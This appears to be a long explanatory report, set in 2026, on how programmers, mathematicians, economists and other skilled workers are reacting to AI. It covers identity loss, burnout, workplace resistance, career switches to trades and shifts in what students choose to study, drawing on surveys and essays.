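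Larger surveys have the same problem. Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, as Our World in Data points out, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also asked people to share its 2026 survey "far and wide" (*The 2026 developer survey is now open for human developers only*, 2026). The State of Web Dev AI survey, which had 7,258 responses in 2026, came with a warning that developers who use and care about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it (reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

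More responses do not correct the bias from who chooses to answer. If 40% of developers dislike AI but are half as likely as the others to take part, they will make up 25% of respondents, however many people the survey reaches. With 14,428 answers, the random error in Stack Overflow's 62% is less than one percentage point, but the error from who chose to answer could be many times larger, and nobody knows its direction. Comparisons between years are somewhat safer if the questions stay the same and the same sorts of people answer. Even so, a rise in burnout could partly mean that more burned-out people took part.

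### Fear that the skill will lose its price

Personal accounts can show the reasoning behind a reaction, though not how common it is. In *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025), The Incredible Holk, a programmer in Silicon Valley, describes asking his wife during a car journey in March 2025 what they should do if in two to five years "all of my skills are economically worthless".

He had just tried a coding agent that wrote code, ran it, read the error messages and tried again. Until then he had done much of that himself, copying error messages into a chat window. He thought such agents might improve quickly because a computer can check code, which lets a model practise without more text written by people. Around the same time he read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. He found the timetable absurd, but not the individual steps.

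His wife asked whether he believed that computers would soon do all his work. "Probably not," he said, but the possibility seemed real enough to plan for. Even a small chance of losing decades of earnings justifies some preparation, just as people insure a house against an unlikely loss. His explanation of why machines learn to code so fast has held up well, though a program can pass all its tests and still be something no customer wants.

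### The sceptical case

In 2023, after OpenAI presented GPT-4, many people on Twitter predicted that front-end developers (those who build the visible part of a website) would be obsolete within a year or two. Josh Comeau (2025), a web developer who sells programming courses, revisits those predictions in *The Post-Developer Era* and finds that companies are still hiring developers.

His main argument is that AI can write code without doing the developer's job. When news outlets reported that AI wrote over a quarter of new code at Google, he replied that a skilled person was still guiding and editing all of it. He compares using his own coding agent to driving with cruise control, because the car mostly goes where he points it but drifts out of its lane if he lets go of the wheel. Somebody who couldn't code would not notice when the agent went wrong. He also cites a team's test of Devin,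 an agent whose makers presented it as a replacement for developers. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks the team gave it.

Comeau blamed the poor job market on high interest rates, competition from the many good developers whom large companies had laid off, and employers who wrongly believed that AI would soon make developers unnecessary. He thought there might be a "developer renaissance" within a year or two, once employers saw their mistake.

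Some of this is now out of date. A result of three tasks out of 20 doesn't show what the agents of late 2026 can do, and Comeau thought in 2025 that progress was becoming incremental, shortly before models began to prove famous theorems. His point about supervision has held up better, since Epoch AI was still finding mistakes in November 2026 that an employee would have been expected to catch. But his remark about mistaken employers undermines the reassurance he offers beginners. If a company stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work, applicants miss out on jobs even if the company is wrong.

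### Confidence that people will decide what to build

Other engineers find reassurance in the parts of the job besides writing code. Abram (2026), in *The machine didn't take your craft. You gave it up*, says the hardest parts were always understanding systems, tracking down strange faults, designing software that survives heavy use, and making decisions that save months of trouble. He thinks language models can do none of this, and that a developer's real value lies in "knowing what should exist in the first place, and why".

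He probably misjudges which tasks models can do. In Stack Overflow's survey, 61% of those who develop with AI use it for debugging, which is on his list of things models cannot do. His confidence has more support when it comes to deploying, running or troubleshooting software that customers already depend on, for which only 20% use AI. Epoch AI's tests also suggest that models are still weak at judgement.

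Even if humans still decide what to build, that work may not keep today's engineers employed at today's pay. One person can make the decisions for many agents. Engineers would also have to compete for this work with product managers, founders and customers, many of whom know the market better and no longer need a programmer to build a first version. The engineers with the best prospects are probably those who understand both the customer's problem and how software fails.

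### When the enjoyable part disappears

Some engineers have kept their salaries but lost the part of the job they liked. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) calls this "craft identity disruption". One participant says that writing code was "sort of who I was" and adds, "now I'm a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another asks whether he can stand behind work the machine has made. The study treats such changes as psychologically costly when they threaten something people value about their profession and exceed their ability to cope.

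Research on professional identity helps explain why a change in tasks can hurt so much. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) describes this identity as the skills, values, motives and experiences by which people define themselves in a professional role. Earlier research on trainee doctors found that when people's work doesn't match their identity, they do "identity work" to make the two match again. A programmer who now spends the day reviewing AI-written code can try to change the work, come to see reviewing as real engineering, or leave.

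GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* describes people who have managed the second of these adjustments. The developers most advanced in their use of AI told the company's researcher that they were less "code producer" than "creative director of code". These interviews show that the adjustment is possible, but not that it is usual, because GitHub sells AI coding tools and people who have embraced such tools are the least likely to mourn the old way of working.

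Annie Vella, an engineering leader who wrote a master's thesis on AI coding assistants, has met many people who find it harder. In her research, 77% of engineers reported spending less time writing code, and nearly half worried that their core skills might become secondary to prompting. *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists* (Bilić Arar, 2026) quotes her view that engineers are turning from builders into overseers, who look "suspiciously like… managers". Many had chosen programming because they did not want to manage.

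Bilić Arar argues that this loss of identity, not workload, is burning out the best engineers, but the main study in her article links burnout to workload. Researchers at Oregon State University surveyed 442 professional developers at 56 organisations. They used the Job Demands–Resources model, in which people burn out when a job demands more than their support, skills and control over their work allow them to handle. Heavier workloads and organisational pressure connected with AI were associated with more burnout. The survey cannot show which causes the other, since exhausted people may also experience the same workload as heavier, but it gives no reason to dismiss workload.

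Overwork and loss of meaning can also reinforce each other. One developer in the Oregon State study moved "mountains of work" with AI while losing passion for the work. Some of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents no longer fully understood the code they approved, and one person in TechEquity's survey doubted they could still program by hand. If this becomes common, it could hurt engineers' pay as well as their pride, because an engineer who cannot follow the code is of little use for checking it.

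### Why many coders do not resent the tools

Writers, photographers and musicians often regard generative AI as theft. Anil Dash, a technologist and writer who has programmed since childhood, says his artist friends struggle to understand why so many programmers don't. Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, gives three reasons:

- Programmers have shared code openly for more than half a century, so they are used to others reusing their work.
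- Their tools have long automated some of the writing, which makes AI feel like less of a break with the past.
- They have little tradition of organising as workers, and many identify with management because they hope to found companies themselves.

He also thinks AI takes away the most human part of artists' work and leaves them the drudgery, whereas for coders, language models "take away the drudgery and leave the human, soulful parts to you". This would explain much of the excitement in the surveys. A product manager told Segal and Rachitsky that work had become fun again, like being in an amusement park, and 64% of their respondents felt excited. Only 33% felt hopeful, though, so it seems many people enjoy the tools but don't trust what they will lead to.

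What counts as drudgery depends on the person. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* complained that AI was taking away "all the fun parts". People who love elegant code never saw writing it as the tedious stage before the real work. Dash recognises this, comparing programming to knitting and woodworking, where getting something exactly right is a pleasure in itself. He writes that "There's a real grief here" for people who spent decades mastering the craft.

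### Losing income and losing meaning

Dash separates programmers who mainly wanted a stable, well-paid career from those for whom coding is part of who they are. He expects employers to dismiss many in the first group, which he believes is larger, while many in the second may keep working in a job they hardly recognise. He gives no figures for either group's size, and plenty of people surely belong to both. His claim that AI writes code ten thousand times more cheaply than a person leaves out the cost of checking it. But the distinction is useful, because people who fear for their income and people who miss their craft need different kinds of help.

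Psychologists make a similar distinction between quantitative job insecurity, the fear of losing a job, and qualitative job insecurity, the fear of losing what makes it worth having, such as interesting tasks, good prospects or regular pay rises. The fear of doing more for the same pay is qualitative insecurity, even though it is about money. An engineer can have either fear without the other. One with enough savings to retire may still grieve for the craft, while another who never enjoyed programming may love the new tools but be terrified of losing the income that pays the mortgage.

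Savings, severance pay, unemployment insurance or another marketable skill can protect a household from lost income, but they won't make reviewing AI-written code more satisfying. Learning to use AI only partly solves the income problem. It may be necessary to stay employed, but a skill that nearly everyone in the trade acquires will seldom raise pay, and 79% of those learning something new in Stack Overflow's survey want to improve their AI skills.

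Employers can do more about meaning and overwork. They could let engineers write some of the code themselves, give juniors problems to solve without AI, or avoid raising targets each time a tool gets faster. Pluralsight's research links a culture of learning and a sense of belonging with greater resilience among developers adapting to AI. Nearly a quarter of the developers in the Oregon State study said their organisation gave them no meaningful support in learning to use the tools. In Segal and Rachitsky's data, burnout was more closely related to how effective a person's manager was than to role, company size or feelings about AI. Good management may therefore relieve much of the distress, though it cannot stop the market price of code from falling.

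Some engineers have already given up income because the work no longer meant enough to them. Vella told Bilić Arar about a company where several resigned at the same time. Some were leaving the industry, while others hoped the job would eventually go back to what it had been. That seems unlikely, because software buyers, unlike concertgoers, rarely care whether a human made what they are paying for.

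## How have scholars and other skilled workers reacted?

Many programmers comfort themselves that AI takes over only the tedious part of their job. Mathematicians find this harder to believe, because many of them love proving theorems and their profession gives prizes for it. Their salaries are less directly at risk than programmers' salaries, since most mathematicians work for universities and don't depend on selling their proofs.

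### Mathematicians in the summer and autumn of 2026

In August, the day after OpenAI released solutions to ten research problems, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community". Coda Story's report on her essay lists some worries that people outside mathematics also have: losing jobs, AI companies using people's work without credit, and students no longer learning properly.

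In September, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution, about 150 students, postdocs and professors in Berkeley heard a talk by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up. He warned them that the profession they were graduating into "might not even exist". The audience was so angry that they interrupted every slide with questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

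As in software, people at the start of their careers seem to have the most to fear. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes that he would be thrilled with the new tools if progress stopped here, but that students and researchers without tenure are "freaking out", and that this is understandable. Some established mathematicians fear for the whole subject. Daniel Litt told a reporter there was a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

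The results of October and November divided people who agreed about how good the machines were. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's mass release of papers, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, dismisses this complaint in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), where he imagines the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Ramanujan who had wanted all his strange new identities. But Aaronson also wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, partly because people who understood the new ideas could find uses for them.

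Aaronson was already gloomy in September, when he wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that his field had treated since the 1970s as a warm-up for its most famous open problem. Aaronson (2026) begins *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* by saying that he doesn't even like alcohol much.

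### Bessis's reply to a doctoral student

Before most of these results, a student finishing a PhD in another subject asked the mathematician David Bessis how to cope with claims that AGI would do all intellectual labour within one to three years. The student also asked whether the great research people were doing was "all for naught". In *Letter to a PhD student*, Bessis doubts the timetable but still expects a "mass extinction event" for the career strategies that intellectuals have relied on.

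Bessis argues that, outside fields such as engineering and biomedicine, there is very little demand for the science that professors produce. In his account, universities grew in the late twentieth century because more young people wanted degrees, and research served partly as a perk for the teachers and partly as a way to rank them. Much of that research was original but not valuable. Machines can search thousands of papers, spot a hidden connection, apply a known technique and write up the result, and he accepts that this is enough to produce original research.

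Bessis thinks people will still have to decide why a question is worth studying and whether the answer helps anyone make sense of the world. Such questions can't be stated precisely enough to give to a machine. He cites radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists because he expected computers to read scans better soon, but ten years later the United States had a shortage of radiologists. Bessis concludes that the job always involved more than spotting tumours. He advises the student to finish the PhD, keep trying new tools, and ask every year or so whether the work would still be interesting without the need to earn a living.

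The weakest step is from work that only people can do to work that somebody will pay for. If one researcher can choose questions for a hundred machines, a university may need far fewer researchers, even if choosing well is difficult and important. Bessis's own history of academia makes this worse, because it implies that universities never paid mainly for the research. His test of whether the student would do the work without needing an income is a good guide to what to study, but it leaves out the loss that many doctoral students fear. (One reader commented that the letter had made them more anxious.)

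The shortage of radiologists is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows only that a profession can thrive while machines do part of its work, and radiologists, unlike mathematicians, need a licence to practise. Machines may also learn to choose questions. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making new conjectures and insightful definitions, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

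### Work that remains after the proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) makes a more specific proposal for what mathematicians could do. He splits problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI greatly speeds up the first two, so correct proofs will pile up faster than anyone can understand them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis provided an example three months later. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

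Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. The present rewards discourage explanatory work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but he had removed the incentive by claiming the result.

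This would give mathematicians plenty of useful work, but a backlog raises their pay only if somebody will pay to clear it. Tao notes that referees work voluntarily and get little credit, and he expects AI to become considerably better at explaining proofs. He also believes that acceptance by the community will remain a slow, human process. He is probably right as long as the community consists of people, but that does not determine how many mathematicians will have paid jobs.

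Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that mathematicians treat themselves as spectators when they ask what will happen to mathematics, and that they should ask what they want to happen. Some have started to do this, including thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October to work on questions such as how to evaluate research and how to deal with AI companies (Harvard CMSA, *Proofs and Prompts*, 2026). But mathematicians can only partly control the direction of their subject when other people own the computers. OpenAI, for example, did not need the profession's agreement to try its models on some 4,000 problems.

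### Lederman on losing discovery

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, sets aside the question of income. He asks whether human life would lose something irreplaceable if machines did all necessary work better than people and everyone's needs were met.

Lederman begins with discovery, because it can run out. Once Roald Amundsen had reached the South Pole in December 1911, Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later, could no longer discover it. If making discoveries is valuable in itself, and machines make all of them, people lose that value for good. Lederman was brought up to believe that discovery has this value, but he now rejects the idea. He argues that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved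 all those patients. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of its effects, including the discoverer's joy and understanding, and not because of who made it first.

The example doesn't quite fit AI. The alien's penicillin was no use to anyone on Earth, so patients still needed Fleming. But if a machine would have found the same drug a week before a chemist did, the chemist saves nobody the machine would not have saved. The example therefore shows that being first is unimportant, but it doesn't address AI's threat to people's sense of being needed.

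Lederman accepts that meeting other people's needs makes a life better, and that no longer being able to do so would be a real loss. But he thinks love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for it, and he calls it narcissism to mourn the end of disease because one can no longer be the hero who cures it. This argument is convincing for medicine, but less so for pure mathematics or philosophy, where a machine's success may relieve nobody's suffering. For those fields, he relies on the value of understanding something even if a machine understood it first, and admits that this does little for him personally: "I was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it."

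He compares his feelings to grief for the dying dialects of an Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. Hardly anyone there wants to return to the poverty people lived in when they spoke them, but the loss still hurts. The engineers who miss writing code by hand but would not give up their new tools may feel something similar.

One reader of Lederman's essay feared that people would be too worried about food and shelter to wonder about meaning. Lederman agreed that sharing the gains was the more urgent problem and said he had deliberately considered the best case. Another reader thought that only academics could find purpose in hobbies. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, unusually dependent on their work for a sense of worth. If he is right, essays by professors exaggerate how much most people would mind losing their jobs to machines, provided they kept the income.

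### Economists and the White House council

Economists mostly argue about whether employers still need junior staff. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, started the argument in October by saying that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. After many former colleagues objected, Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimating that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 did when he ran it.

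Furman's evidence is mainly his own career. As a junior member of the Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s, he tracked data, wrote short memos and drafted reports, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that job. The rest included errands such as finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then the council's chair, after a spill. When Furman later became chair himself, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the President and testifying to Congress. He stresses that how exposed a job is to AI has nothing to do with talent. He expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, a White House body that negotiates and manages policy, to be safer than some senior analysts at the Council of Economic Advisers.

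This is an informed guess, since nobody has run the council with ten people. Furman's own experiment gives some reason for caution. EconoTimes reports that a system he built wrote a 65-page economics paper within about six hours of a short prompt, but that he judged it below the standard of a mid-level journal. However, most White House memos do not have to meet that standard.

Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, collected replies from people who had done similar work. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said the job depended on reading the room, and he thought AI was bad at this and probably always would be. That protects the jobs of advisers who are in the room, as Furman also expects. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools at two federal offices, found that better and faster research increased demand so much that the offices needed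 more economists. Demand for the council's work would have to grow 3.5-fold to keep all 35 jobs there. Such growth could happen in a department with a long list of neglected questions, but it is less likely at the council because a president has limited time to read memos.

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked at the council, thinks Furman has confused its tasks with its mission, which is to stop bad ideas. She thinks AI models often fail to object to bad ideas. In the 1960s the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow wrote a memo there against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, and he later called it the most valuable thing he had done. Sahm argues that economists on leave from a university or on loan from the Fed have less to lose by saying no than political appointees, and she found that the newest staff were often best at noticing when something was wrong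 (凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026) summarises her reply). Her argument bears more on whom the council should keep than on how many, since a council of ten could still include several people on leave.

Her other objection is harder to answer. Furman's former staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found the Yale Budget Lab, which no model will do. But most of the benefit of training young economists goes to their later employers rather than to the council that trains them. Each employer therefore saves money by cutting its junior posts and hoping that others will keep theirs. If they all do this, the supply of experienced people runs out some years later, after the managers who made the savings have moved on.

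Data on economists' output also show a growing gap between senior and junior researchers. Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang combined publication records with a survey of 227 academic economists. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), they found only weak evidence that AI had raised the average number of working papers. Greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller gap in output between economists with and without research assistants, but a larger one between senior and junior researchers, even though juniors used AI more. Jiang and Wang infer that AI carries out projects and makes the experience needed to direct them more valuable.

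Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) reach a different result for the social and behavioural sciences, where adopting AI was associated with a sizeable rise in published papers, especially among early-career researchers. Both results could be right if young researchers who adopt AI gain a lot compared with those who don't, while senior people in heavily exposed fields gain even more. In either case, a longer list of publications helps a job applicant less if the other applicants have longer lists too.

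### Do licences and clients make people less worried?

In October 2026, news outlets ran headlines saying that scientists and engineers were leaving jobs that AI had changed "beyond recognition". The headlines were based on a YouGov survey of 4,126 employees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, which SThree commissioned and published on 20 October. In the survey, 16% said they had seen colleagues leave for this reason in the past year. The survey also found that 32% said senior employees were doing work that juniors used to do, which may matter more for careers.

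The 16% is the share of respondents who saw a colleague leave, not the share of staff who left. If each respondent would know about departures among 20 colleagues, and departures were spread evenly, 16% would know of one even if fewer than 1% of staff had left. Respondents also had to judge why their colleagues resigned. SThree, which supplies specialist staff to employers, has a commercial interest in the idea that experts are leaving their jobs, and its chief executive describes this as an opportunity for businesses to hire them.

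If licensing rules and clients who prefer a human protect jobs, doctors and lawyers should worry less than most. The radiologists' experience is consistent with this. Trainee lawyers have less protection because they cannot yet sign off on legal work.

How people feel about AI doesn't closely follow this pattern. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses the employer-review website Glassdoor's analysis of how people in different occupations write about AI in workplace reviews. Directors and more senior managers were the most positive. Software engineers, who need no licence, were positive on balance, while insurance claims adjusters, who need one in many American states and deal with claimants all day, were strikingly hostile. *科技从业者情绪调查* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that designers and researchers were the most anxious of the technology workers whom Segal and Rachitsky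 surveyed.

| Occupation | Licence | Contact with clients | Reaction to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims adjusters | In many US states | Constant | Very negative (Merchant) |
| Directors and above | No | Varies | Most positive (Merchant) |
| Software engineers | No | Varies | Positive on balance (Merchant) |
| Designers at technology firms | No | Varies | Among the most anxious (虎嗅网) |
| Research mathematicians | No | Little | Grief and anger, some optimism (Quanta Magazine) |

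These reactions are not strictly comparable, because Glassdoor reviewers who mention AI may have unusually strong feelings about it, and disliking a tool is different from fearing for one's job. But the comparison suggests that whether a profession requires a licence is a poor predictor of how its members feel about AI. Merchant thinks the difference is due to power. A director chooses the software and gets credit for the savings, while an adjuster has to use whatever the company buys. This would also explain why programmers, who often choose their own tools, like AI more than their exposure to it would suggest. It doesn't explain the reaction of mathematicians, who can choose not to use AI but can't stop it from proving the theorem they are working on.

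### Resistance at work

In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported that nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI. Sabotage could mean anything from corrupting data to quietly not opening a chatbot, and only the former would be alarming. Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, used a milder term in a June survey of 1,005 employed Americans, half of whom said they were actively resisting new AI tools.

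Lichtenberg's explanation is that workers can tell AI is making them poorer, as Apollo's wage study suggests it is. Even if Apollo is right, it is doubtful that this motivates them, because pay that is 6.7% lower than it would have been without AI can still be rising, and no pay slip shows the difference. The reasons respondents gave in Software Finder's survey are more believable. 45% held back for fear of becoming replaceable, and only 16% thought their company was adopting AI for genuine business value rather than because of hype or competitors.

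Those who resisted AI tools earned about 20% less than those who embraced them, $65,645 compared with $81,526. Lichtenberg points out that managers and other well-paid people with secure jobs are more likely to adopt AI, so being well paid may lead people to embrace the tools more than embracing them raises pay.

Fear of becoming replaceable can be a rational reason to resist AI. Suppose a clerk knows from experience which suppliers send faulty invoices and which customers pay late but reliably. Her employer asks her to write this down so that an AI agent can handle the accounts. The company keeps the savings, and she becomes easier to replace. The payroll evidence suggests that AI has so far replaced what people can learn from books more than what they learn from practice, and she would be putting her practical knowledge into written form. She might cooperate if the company guaranteed her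 job or shared the savings with her. Without such a deal, withholding her knowledge protects her only if her colleagues do the same, because the company needs only one of them to share it.

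## How are people changing their careers and savings, and does the economics support them?

Refusing to write down what they know may delay workers' replacement, but it provides no income once the job is gone. People who expect their work to lose value are therefore also changing occupation, learning to supervise AI, choosing different degrees and saving money. Each step means giving up time or money now for protection later, so its value depends heavily on how soon pay falls.

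### Leaving for manual, public or in-person work

A software engineer whom The Guardian calls Chris gave up a corporate career of about ten years to join the police in a large East Coast city in the US. He left voluntarily, saying that AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding and that corporate work no longer felt secure. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) retells his story and others that The Guardian and Canada's Globe and Mail published in the autumn. Jim O'Quinn, a 54-year-old graphic designer in Ontario, became a personal trainer. Eugene Kuznietsov left digital marketing in Toronto, a field he calls "dead", and co-founded a company that repairs and installs glass doors and windows. Vanessa Hsia left public relations to study comparative literature, and a former advertising producer now acts and works as a barista.

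Only some of these moves make sense as bets on future pay. Hsia was burnt out, and a master's degree in comparative literature offers no obvious protection from competition with language models. Chris disliked what his job had become, and someone willing to take a pay cut to leave a job has reason to go whatever happens to future pay. Kuznietsov's move is probably the easiest to defend economically. He sells physical work, and Anthropic's coding agent now does much of his company's administration, so he benefits from the technology that drove him out of marketing.

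Nobody knows how many people have done something similar, but surveys find that many would consider changing careers. In late 2025, more than 60% of over 3,000 white-collar professionals told the job site FlexJobs that they would consider a skilled trade for stability. *How AI Is Forcing Young People to Change Their Career Orientation*, in To Vima, cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of Americans aged 16 to 34 were considering a career change because of AI.

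Records of what people do show smaller movements. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the number of Americans under 25 in registered apprenticeships rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains people from other fields to teach, rose by 30% in 2026, and its chief executive says many of the newcomers feared that AI would eliminate their old jobs. Stuff reports that British hiring of workers born since 1997 into construction and the trades grew by 16.8% in the year to January 2026. But an 18-year-old who starts an apprenticeship has not left an office job, and may have chosen the trade because they like the work.

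The trades pay well now. Alter (2026), in *Should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, quotes Annie Lowrey of The Atlantic, who writes that early-career manual workers earn six figures in many American regions. A recruiter told Fortune (2026) that demand for electricians and technicians had surged because of the construction of AI infrastructure. Such work is therefore a worse hedge than it appears, because if AI disappoints and investors stop funding data centres, electricians may lose work just when office careers turn out to be safe. Manual work can also be hard on the body. Alter cites a study that found 105 over-exertion injuries requiring time off per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 in construction as a whole.

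Pay in a trade will also fall if many office workers retrain for it, because office workers greatly outnumber the members of any one trade. Suppose a region has 1,000 electricians and 10,000 office workers, and 5% of the office workers retrain as electricians. The number of electricians rises by half. If customers spend the same total on electrical work as before, each electrician's income falls by a third. If customers respond more strongly to lower prices, so that the elasticity of demand for electricians is 2, each electrician's income still falls by 18%.

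Demand could shrink at the same time. Personal trainers and window installers depend on customers with spare money, and many of those customers earn the salaries that are predicted to collapse. Police officers and teachers are less exposed because governments set their pay, but governments raise much of the money by taxing wages. In the most drastic scenario of Korinek and colleagues, however, physical jobs still gain from AI after displaced office workers crowd into them, as long as robotics does not advance rapidly.

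### Staying to direct and check AI

Most people seem to be staying in their jobs and learning to supervise AI tools. The New Republic's *For White-Collar Workers, AI Also Stands for “Apocalyptic Insecurity”* describes Claire, a 34-year-old data scientist in New York. AI agents took over most of her coding within a few months, and she wonders whether she is now an AI engineer or a manager of AI agents.

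This strategy requires little sacrifice, because the worker keeps a salary while learning and can still leave later. Carson Gross, a programmer whom Willison quotes, finds it hard to imagine that knowing how to solve problems with computers will be worth less than it is today. Even if that knowledge stays valuable, he may be too optimistic about pay, which depends on how many such people employers need and how much the supervision they provide is worth.

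The value of checking an AI agent's work depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Suppose 10% of its draft contracts contain an error that would cost the client $5,000, and a lawyer who spends an hour on each draft catches 80% of the errors. Her check is worth $400 on average (0.1 × 0.8 × $5,000). If only 1% of drafts contain such an error, her check is worth $40, and a sensible client will pay no more than that for her hour. She could keep her income by moving to contracts where a mistake costs $500,000, because a check there is worth $4,000 even at the lower error rate. But there are fewer contracts of that size, and she would have to compete with the lawyers who already handle them.

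Supervising AI therefore remains paid work longest where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, or where the law requires a person to take responsibility for the result. It is a much weaker plan for people whose work is cheap to redo, such as newsletter illustrators, because a company can replace a bad illustration by generating another.

### Choosing work that is hard to turn into training data

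Soon after OpenAI announced o3, the writer Pradyumna Prasad advised people to look for work that is hard to turn into training data. Developers need either problems with checkable answers or many recorded examples, and a job that has no clear right answer and leaves few records provides neither.

This was largely right about which abilities AI would develop first. Since then, AI has improved most in mathematics and programming. In American payroll data, beginners, whose knowledge comes mostly from textbooks, have fared worse than experienced workers.

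The advice has held up less well for a whole career, because companies pay people to turn undocumented skills into data. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes Bettina Blass, a freelance journalist in Germany since 2003. She noticed a significant decline in writing assignments, which she attributed to AI, and then spent a year and a half working with a start-up on a tool that turns press releases, police alerts and community notices into news articles. Refusing the work would have protected her only if other journalists had refused too, as with the clerk who knows the suppliers.

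So a skill stays out of the training data only while recording it costs more than a developer could earn from the result. Suppose a developer has to spend $20 million on experts to document and grade one kind of work, and can then charge a tenth of what employers now pay for it. If 200,000 people do that work for $75,000 a year each, employers pay $15 billion a year in total, and the developer recovers its money in about five days of sales. If only 200 people do it at the same salary, recovering the money takes more than 13 years. Prasad's advice therefore suits small, unusual specialisms better than the large professions that most graduates enter.

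Even a small specialism is risky. A model may learn to do the work without any data from that field, just as general models have solved many research problems in mathematics that nobody had prepared them for. A specialist who loses the job will also find few other employers who want the same skill.

### Changing what to study

More students than working professionals have changed direction. The number of undergraduates studying computer science at American four-year colleges fell by 8.1% in autumn 2025, from about 659,700 to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. It fell by a further 12.4% in autumn 2026, according to preliminary figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), bringing the total drop to almost a fifth in two years. Enrolment in health subjects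 at four-year colleges rose by 6.2% in autumn 2026, while the total number of students hardly changed.

MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports how abruptly computer science enrolment can change at a single college. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in one year. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below.

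Goldman Sachs has some of the best evidence that AI is part of the reason. Its economists rated more than 180 subjects by the automation risk of the occupations their recent graduates had entered. They found that students moved away from the riskier subjects in 2025–26, a pattern that had not existed before 2024–25 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *College students are voting with their feet on AI*). Computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10%, while health care and engineering gained about 3% on average.

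But the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no sign that students are avoiding AI-exposed degrees in general. It classes engineering as exposed too, and engineering has not shrunk. Goldman Sachs treats engineering as one of the safer fields, so the two analyses disagree partly about how to measure exposure. If engineering is exposed, students may be avoiding one subject with a bad job market rather than every subject that AI threatens.

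Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, examined more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 colleges and found that computer science's share of enrolment had fallen for the first time in about two decades. He does not claim that AI caused the fall. According to The Next Web, the other possible causes he gives include the weak market for junior developers, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*, so some students have probably chosen these subjects over computer science, although AI threatens them just as much. International students matter mostly at graduate level, and their number fell by 4.3% in the year to spring 2026, according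 to the Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends*.

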